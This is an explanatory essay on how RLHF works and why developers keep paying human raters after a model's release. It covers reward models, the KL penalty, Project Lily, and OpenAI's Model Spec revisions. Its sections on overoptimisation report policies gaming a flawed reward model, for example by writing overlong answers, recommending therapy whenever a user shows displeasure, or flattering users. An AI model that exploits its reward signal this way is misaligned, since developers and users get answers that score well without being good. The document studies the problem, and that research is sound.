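# Why deployed AI models still need human raters

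## How human ratings shape a model, and what continues after release

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company pays people, called raters, to compare answers under written guidelines. It then trains a second model to predict the raters' choices, and adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI made models trained this way the default on its commercial service in January 2022. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have all been trained with some version of RLHF.

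Human rating continues after a model is released. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, and that Anthropic had confirmed using human review to improve its own models. This can seem odd, since a released chatbot answers its users without any rater's help. Whether developers still need any human judgement after release is a separate question from how much they need. A company could need raters and still manage with a tenth as many.

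### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs a language model through an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's account of how it first used human ratings to train a product, points out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model ought to know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

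Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The model now answers like an assistant, but the example answers are slow to write and don't show the model which of its own answers are bad.

So the raters move from writing answers to judging them. The main reason, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Raters usually make a preference comparison, saying which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number, and that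 tests on artificial tasks suggested comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Raters in that study picked the best of four answers. Ouyang's raters ranked four to nine at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs from a single reading of the prompt.

A comparison shows only that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives on the screen, as Lambert stresses. All of the answers may be wrong, but the model can still learn something from the choice of the least bad one.

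### The reward model

Raters cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it tries out in training, so the developer builds a stand-in. The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To link those numbers to the raters' choices, developers commonly use a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

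$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. The calculation is *e*^1.2 / (*e*^1.2 + *e*^0.2), or about 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22). Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because only the gap between the scores matters. Since the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scale so that the raters' own written answers averaged zero.

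The developer trains the reward model by adjusting it until its predictions fit the raters' recorded choices. For each pair of answers, the developer computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a wrong prediction changes the model more than a right one. The formula assumes each answer has one hidden score, so it treats differences in what raters want as noise around a shared preference. Some of that noise is always present. OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of raters from the group that had supplied their training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

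### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drifting

In the last stage the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions, which here are answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats with new prompts, and no person judges the answers. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for this stage had no human labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on 2 million answers, using 5,000 human comparisons for a writing-style task and 60,000 for summarising, or about 400 and 33 automatic scores per human comparison. That ratio makes the method affordable, but it also means that any mistake in the reward model is repeated across many answers that no person checks.

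For this reason developers do not simply maximise the score. The standard objective, in the notation of Rafailov and colleagues with some subscripts removed, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the policy, and π with the subscript "ref" the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

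For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one. If training has made an answer twenty times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so a reward of 1.2 falls to 0.9. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, and the same reward falls to −0.3.

Ziegler and colleagues observed that a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment would end up writing incoherent text, and that the penalty keeps the text sensible by holding the policy close to a competent language model. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing into a few stock answers that happen to score well. Most importantly, it keeps the policy's output near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. This limits overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

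The objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. In both cases, the ratings can only reweight answers that the starting model could already give. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and reported that it used less than 2% as much computing and data as pretraining.

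Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from this solution, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), but the method still needs the comparisons.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI called the models it trained this way InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they could spot potentially harmful output. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers, and did most of the final judging.

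Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

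One concern is that the people whose preferences shaped the model also evaluated it. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" three years earlier, because it shows that a model has fitted its raters' judgements but not that those judgements capture what anyone cares about. OpenAI partly addressed this by hiring a separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters. But they came from the same vendors, so the check shows little more than that the model doesn't please only its own forty raters.

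In a second comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of academic language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what customers ask for. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. People had to judge the responses to requests such as "list five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" because there is no answer key to mark them against.

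Most of the prompts came from people who were using an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had deployed in January 2021. Raters therefore judged the next version mostly on prompts that customers had written for a released one.

### What ratings are for once a model is out

The weights of a released model do not degrade over time. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing Claude model ID, and that a changed model gets a new ID. Small differences in behaviour can still appear, because the software around the model (request routing, safety filters and the procedure for picking each word) may change while the weights stay the same. None of that software depends on new ratings, so the models now on sale would keep answering much as they do now even if all the raters stopped work.

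Developers therefore still need human ratings after release to help train the next version of a model, measure the current one, and settle what counts as a good answer, although the model can run without them.

The most familiar use of human ratings after release is training the next version. Raters compare answers from the current best policy, and the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, then uses it to train a new policy. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this cycle can repeat indefinitely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers it hires through data-work platforms. A new version does not strictly require new ratings, though, because developers can reuse old comparisons or replace some human ratings with AI feedback (judgements by another language model). The InstructGPT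 models that OpenAI put on sale in 2022 were updated versions of the ones in Ouyang's paper, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method.

Measuring a trained model's quality requires judgements from outside the training loop. The reward model's score is a poor guide by then, because training has pushed the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. OpenAI therefore evaluated InstructGPT mainly by raters' preferences on prompts from new customers. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, invented facts, or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant. Such ratings are useful even if they are never used for training, because developers can use them to check how well the released model is performing and whether a possible replacement is better.

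Raters' least visible role is helping to define a good answer. Developers rarely have a complete definition before they hire raters. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its models followed the preferences of both the raters who produced the data and the researchers who guided them through written instructions, comments on particular examples and informal conversation. What counted as a good answer could also differ between stages of a project. When InstructGPT users asked for something potentially harmful, OpenAI had raters prioritize helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how someone would use the text, and replaced the question with narrower ones that raters could answer from the text alone.

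Project Lily looks like the same activity on a larger scale. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises Cox's investigation, describes contractors who write down what the user was trying to do, then critique several candidate replies and rate them from one to seven. The goals concern manner as much as substance, with less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), fewer emojis and more restrained language. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information but not to begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". One reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, which is roughly what one would expect if the company is still working out what it wants.

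Other large developers pay for this work too. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company works with contractors to improve the quality of its training data. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces the Guardian's report that thousands of workers rate and moderate the output of Gemini and Google's search summaries through a single contractor, GlobalLogic. This spending is decent evidence that the companies find human ratings valuable, but weaker evidence that nothing else could replace them.

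### Raters, users, expert testers and moderators

Several groups of people judge a chatbot's output, and press accounts often treat them as one. Raters are paid, follow guidelines, and usually judge answers to somebody else's question, which is a handicap. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a rater who sees only the prompt may misread what the user intended. Project Lily's contractors write a summary of the user's intent, presumably to make them think about it.

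Users know what they wanted, and they rate answers without guidelines. They give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers when the product shows them side by side. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, the company may train on this feedback or use it only to compare models.

Expert testers are specialists who probe a model by hand for particular dangers or weaknesses, such as helping someone make a pathogen. They work in campaigns, which a developer may skip for a given release. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used automated tests and held no expert sessions on chemical and biological risks, because it judged that the model could not do more than the stronger Claude Mythos 5 already could. Anthropic describes the crowd workers, by contrast, as a standing arrangement.

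Content moderators check whether a conversation breaks the rules or suggests that someone may come to harm, and their review may lead to action on an account. Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks of this type, according to Tom's Hardware, and its reviewers do not verify facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes.

The same workers can do several kinds of task. Anthropic's crowd workers choose between answers, but they also do safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The GlobalLogic staff both rate and moderate. A headcount of "people reviewing AI output" can therefore cover very different work, and only some of it produces the comparisons and scores that shape a model.

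## Why a reward model loses accuracy as the model changes

A reward model predicts raters' choices well only for answers like the ones they judged, and training changes the answers. This is the main technical objection to a company training its next model on a million comparisons it already owns instead of paying for more. While a released model's weights stay fixed, an old reward model will score its answers about as well as it ever did, unless users start asking for very different things. The reward model loses accuracy when the developer trains the released model further or builds a successor.

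A reward model trained on raters' judgments of a sample of answers is reliable for answers that resemble the sample. Training then pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers, which resemble the sample less and less. Some of these answers score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, and training reinforces them too because it selects for high scores. If raters now judge the new answers, the developer can train a reward model that scores them properly and continue training the policy.

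Researchers call the gap that opens in the second step distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now given. Ratings of answers written by the current policy, or by a closely related one, are called on-policy data. The argument is therefore that RLHF needs a continuing supply of on-policy data. The ratings must be right about the new answers, but they don't have to come from people.

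*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the rated sample. The reward model will then score answers partly by length, and the policy will write longer and longer answers. At some point the extra length stops improving the answers, but the score keeps rising because no rater ever compared an overlong answer with a shorter one. The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had seen policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

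### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested the first step directly. The reward model became less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and even less accurate on unfamiliar answers. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells rating work and so has an interest in this result.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on its chat models, describes a similar result. A public reward model from the Open Assistant project predicted 68% to 72% of raters' choices in comparison sets from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Meta's own comparisons, it predicted about 54% for helpfulness and 53% for safety, hardly better than guessing. Meta's own reward models reached 63% and 65%. Some of that gap must come from the guidelines, since Meta's raters used Meta's definition of a good answer and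 the Open Assistant model had not been trained on it.

A reward model can be less accurate on a newer model's answers even when it was trained on answers like them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how Anthropic collected comparisons from three successive kinds of model. The first had no RLHF training, the second wrote several answers and kept the one that an early reward model scored highest, and the third had been through RLHF. Anthropic's final reward model was trained on data from all three, but it predicted 74% of raters' choices on the first set, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the answers getting better, which makes it harder to say which of two is better.

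Meta's figures support that explanation. Its helpfulness reward model was right 81% of the time when the rater had called one answer "significantly better", and 55% of the time when the rater had called it negligibly better or was unsure. The share of these near-ties grew sharply over the months of collection. New ratings can correct mistakes about unfamiliar answers, but they help much less with near-ties, on which raters often disagree. Each new comparison therefore probably adds less to the reward model's accuracy as the policy improves.

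### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model's errors do more damage than random errors would, because training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called overoptimisation. For example, many of Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had gathered the safety data. Raters had tried to provoke the model and had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on what a good response to a harmful request would look like. A bland refusal or a referral scored near the top of the range, and the policy learned to give one everywhere.

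To find out when a reward model starts to lose accuracy, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one and used the other only as a check. The two scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, then diverged, with the reward model used in training producing the higher scores. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same pool of answers and the two reward models could overrate the same bad answers.

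Measuring overoptimisation against human judgement is expensive because it takes a great many ratings at many points in training. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked how the larger model's score changed.

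They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks its favourite. Picking from more candidates moves the chosen answers further from the policy's ordinary output, and the KL divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

An answer at the very top of the reward model's ranking becomes about *n* times as likely, which accounts for the log *n*. Lower-ranked answers gain less or become rarer, and the second term allows for that. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that true quality under best-of-*n* follows

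$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *R* is the gain over the starting policy and α and β are numbers fitted to the experiment. The α part is the gain from choosing by a partly accurate score. The β part is the damage, which grows with the square of *d* and so eventually wins.

Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25. The table shows what happens as the number of candidates grows.

| Candidates per prompt (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | True gain *R* |
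|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Quality peaks when the reward model selects from about 150 answers. When it selects from 22,000 (*d* = 3), quality is a quarter lower than at the peak and no better than when it selects from six. The reward model's score doesn't reflect this decline, since it is higher for the answer selected from 22,000 than for the one selected from 150.

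For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The damage now grows more slowly with distance, but reinforcement learning also moves the model much further to achieve the same improvement, so values of *d* can't be compared between the two methods. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* law on values of *n* up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they ran the experiment up to 60,000. The damage was smaller with larger reward models and with reward models trained on more comparisons. Reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy five times the size peaked at almost the same distance, but Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes.

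Gao and colleagues' interpretation of α and β bears on what fresh ratings can fix. Any reward model's score is part quality and part noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. The answer is still an improvement, and noise of this kind, which they link to α, can never make quality fall. Quality falls only if the reward model gets worse as the answers move away from the rated sample, and they think this accounts for most of β.

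Their curves come from models that are now small and old, and they treat another reward model's scores as the truth. If raters systematically prefer answers that only look right, this causes further overoptimisation that the set-up cannot detect.

### What fresh ratings gained

Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the value of collecting ratings in rounds. Suppose a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal steps and trains a new reward model on new ratings before each one. If α and β stay the same from round to round, and the distances simply add up, the final gain is

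$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 6, again invented numbers, a single round ends with a gain of only 0.6, because the policy has gone well past the point where the gain peaks. Two rounds give 2.7 and four give 4.8. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 2.1, so the first few refreshes add far more per round than later ones. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it implies unlimited gains from unlimited rounds, and Gao and colleagues expected it to break down once the steps became very short. Extra rounds also don't reduce the ordinary noise in α.

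OpenAI had already tried something like this with real raters in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels on the current policy's text during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Raters had to provide three-quarters of the labels gathered after the start by the halfway point, and training paused if they fell behind. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies using the same number of labels, all for text from the original language model.

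Fresh labels made no difference on two simple style tasks. Raters preferred the policy trained with old labels 50% of the time for continuing a passage cheerfully and 48% for continuing it descriptively. On summarising, they preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its table of results gives 64%.) The effect may be smaller than it looks. In the same table, raters preferred a Reddit summariser trained with 30,000 labels over one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons, and it would be odd if more data did that much harm. Repeating the runs with human raters to check was too expensive.

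The difference between the tasks still makes sense. A reward model can learn to recognise cheerful prose from few examples, and it will presumably keep recognising it after the policy has changed a lot. But a summary can go wrong in ways that never occurred in the first batch. The need for fresh ratings therefore depends on the task, and a reward model that judges something simple can stay accurate on answers quite unlike those it was trained on.

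Collecting labels continuously was also difficult in practice. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and by the time anyone noticed a careless rater, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with a full round of training between batches. Anthropic and Meta later did roughly this.

At Anthropic, a round took about a week. Bai and colleagues added each round's comparisons to the earlier ones and retrained on all of them. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they gave raters several versions at once to keep the data varied.

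Raters clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the original data. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that two things besides fresher data could explain this. The newer model was trained on about 20% more data, and they had improved its training settings, for instance by letting the reward model read twice as much of a conversation. To control for both, they compared two policies trained with the same number of comparisons and identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the earliest models, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three kinds of model. Raters again preferred the policy whose data included recent answers.

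Like OpenAI's comparison in 2019, this one kept the number of labels equal, so extra data cannot explain the gain. But it covers only helpfulness and only one pair of training runs. It also does not separate the effect of using recent answers from the effect of using better ones. The later models wrote better answers, and comparisons between good answers might have helped even if an unrelated model had written them.

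Meta worked on a much larger scale, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Meta used these batches to train five successive versions of its chat model by RLHF. *Llama 2* says accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the reward model is not exposed to the latest model's answers, so it is important to gather new comparisons before each round of tuning.

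Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test. Reward-model accuracy on these tests generally rose as the batches accumulated, and it had not levelled off by the end. This shows that more ratings helped, but not that they had to be new, because each batch made the collection both larger and more recent. The last three batches account for 45% of all the comparisons. Unlike Anthropic, Meta did not test datasets of equal size against each other.

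The report also contains some evidence for keeping old data. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in the reward model's training data because they did no harm and might discourage the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. When Meta trained the third version of the policy only on answers sampled from the second, it got worse at writing rhymes. Adding back the best answers from earlier versions fixed the problem.

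### Ways to manage with fewer new ratings

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to stop training before true quality peaks. In the setting that Gao and colleagues studied, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Training settled sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. A developer who stops early needs no new ratings for the reward model, but is limited to the quality that the old ratings can support. Finding the peak also requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which usually means asking people to judge at least a sample of answers.

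Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The policy still learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and training can lead it to produce outputs unlike those in the set.

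Developers also try to get more out of existing ratings. A larger reward model loses less accuracy for a given amount of change in the model. A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. This reduces overoptimisation but hasn't eliminated it in tests so far. LeVine and colleagues adapted a technique for flagging prompts and answers that lie outside the training data. A flag doesn't measure the quality of an unfamiliar answer, but a company can use flags to decide what to have people rate, which could reduce the number of ratings it needs.

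A more ambitious idea is to buy or download a general reward model that judges all kinds of answers well enough that nobody needs to rate each new policy's output. The most relevant test of this idea is *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most written by real users, and for most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers then checked whether a good score predicts a good result in use.

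In best-of-*n* sampling, benchmark scores across 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers that the models picked from 16 candidates. This is a fairly easy test, because choosing the best of 16 shifts the output distribution only slightly, by a KL divergence of 1.8.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. Reward models built on a different starting model than the policy's did much worse, even when they were among the best on the benchmark, and often failed to improve the policy. These included reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own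 reward model with a leading model's recipe instead of using the finished model.

They call this an on-policy effect, by which they mean that the reward model's origins match the policy's, not that people have freshly rated the policy's answers. Their remedy needs no new human labels, because a developer can use existing comparisons to retrain the reward model from a better-matched starting point. Among well-matched reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 69 led to similar results after reinforcement learning. This small benefit from extra accuracy suggests that some developers could manage with fewer ratings than they collect. However, the tests mostly measured skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so they provide little evidence about whether people would like the answers.

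How many ratings are enough is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They show that under simplified assumptions the best possible gain from *M* comparisons, within a KL divergence of *K*, grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The *M* part of the formula arises because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others. At most, a policy can find the best of those 2*M*. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, that best answer improves very slowly as *M* grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling on the possible gain by about 12%. With no comparisons, the possible gain is zero. Under the formula, a developer should also stop the policy at a distance that grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

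To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the best true quality each could achieve through best-of-*n*. For their smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm fit almost as well as the predicted curve, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding of steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

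The argument for far fewer ratings rests on a theory that assumes the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are good, and on experiments that drew every answer from one unchanging model. On-policy collection breaks that assumption because each round uses earlier ratings to produce better answers for the next. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their result shows that collecting ever more ratings of the same model's answers has little value, but a modest number of ratings of a new model's answers could still be worthwhile. Neither this study nor *RewardBench 2* repeats Anthropic's 2022 comparison of fresh human ratings with an equal number of old ones.

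The four-step argument also allows a developer to keep the rounds but have an AI grader label each new batch instead of human raters. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used machine labels, the latter from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. But they defined those labels as the truth, so the labels could not be wrong in their experiments. A real AI grader is also a trained model, and a new policy's answers may differ from its training data. When Meta tested GPT-4 on its comparisons in 2023, GPT-4's choices matched the raters' about 58% of the time, less often than those of Meta's own reward models. Today's graders are much stronger, but a company still needs people to rate some of its latest model's answers to check whether the grader's labels match human judgments. This takes far fewer ratings than having people label every batch.

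## New uses and changed standards: human evaluation of released models

The ratings a developer collects before releasing a model measure how well it answered certain prompts by the standard of that time. After release, even if the weights stay the same, people may start asking other things, facts may change, and the developer may revise its idea of a good answer. The old ratings then no longer measure how well the model does its job.

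### New uses

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence of how people's use of a chatbot changes. Software sorted a sample of about 1.1 million conversations by topic, and no member of the team saw what users had written, according to a summary by the HBS AI Institute. In June 2024, about half of all messages were for work. By July 2025, about 73% were probably unrelated to work, and the number of such messages had grown about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of messages, while writing fell from 36% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The shift away from work came mainly from people changing what they asked for, and less from a change in the mix of new users.

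OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. Still, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, although that is nearly 50 million messages a day. A single figure can't show whether this use grew, as OpenAI thought, and the classifier may have counted some requests for personal advice as "practical guidance", the largest category.

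A change in the mix of requests doesn't always call for new ratings. Suppose raters approved 90% of a model's answers to work questions and 80% of its answers to other questions. If the share of other questions rises from 50% to 73%, average approval falls from 85% to about 83%, and the developer can work that out from the ratings it already has. It can't do this for requests that hardly anyone made before. Someone has to look at a sample of the answers and decide what a good one would be.

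Facts change too, and a model with fixed weights doesn't learn the new ones. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Just before that update, the model's built-in knowledge was 14 months old, so an answer about who runs a company could have earned a good rating at launch and since become wrong. Outdated facts are a weaker reason for paying raters than new uses are, because newer training data or a web search fixes most of the problem and software can check many facts against a current source. Raters are more useful for judging whether the model warns people that its information may be out of date.

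### When the developer changes the standard

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The first version appeared in 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October that year, describes the document as the company's main way of making its important rules and reasons public. OpenAI has listed these revisions since September 2025:

| Date | Main changes |
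|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents that take actions in the world: stay within an agreed scope, limit and disclose side effects |
| 27 October 2025 | Wider guidance on self-harm, now including delusions and mania; a new section on respecting users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers and on questions with false premises; a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits |

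A revision to OpenAI's guidelines can change which answers count as good even if the model stays the same. The October 2025 edition discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Raters working under earlier guidelines might have preferred a warm reply that invited a lonely user to keep chatting. If they did, training the next model on those comparisons would teach it to do something OpenAI doesn't want. Not every revision reverses earlier judgements, though, and OpenAI described parts of this one as making longstanding goals more explicit.

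OpenAI's released models usually lag behind its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company usually writes the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead. It also says that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and that real use includes unusual cases that appear only at scale and that no training process can fully cover.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely six OpenAI models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 provisions of the Spec, with help from GPT-5 and other models. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each model's answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-4o scored lower partly because OpenAI trained it before writing some of the rules. OpenAI calls this effect small, but the published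 scores don't separate it from real improvement. Guo and Wolfe also warn against reading much into the absolute percentages, because the test conversations don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters.

Even this automated test needed people to set it up. At least one researcher reviewed each prompt, and researchers also reviewed every rubric, a short statement of what a compliant answer must do. People labelled sample answers to check the grades the rubrics produced. The grader could then score any number of models without more human labels, until the next revision. A changed standard therefore requires new human judgements, but perhaps only hundreds or thousands of them.

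OpenAI doubts that a more capable model could work out the right standard for itself. It says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but that being "helpful and safe" involves trade-offs between values on which people disagree. This is a good argument for having people set the standard, but a much weaker one for having them apply it to every answer.

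Outsiders can also check whether released models follow their developers' published standards. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for leading developers and found some statements in the standards whose exact wording may be at fault. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers themselves report how well their models follow their specifications after deployment as well as before.

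### What each part of a release review can detect

OpenAI can change a model in ChatGPT without changing its name. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after launch, mostly to the model's personality and helpfulness, and each one needed a review. After the August 2024 update, OpenAI said in its release notes that users tended to prefer the new version, but that describing in detail how the answers differed was still a research problem.

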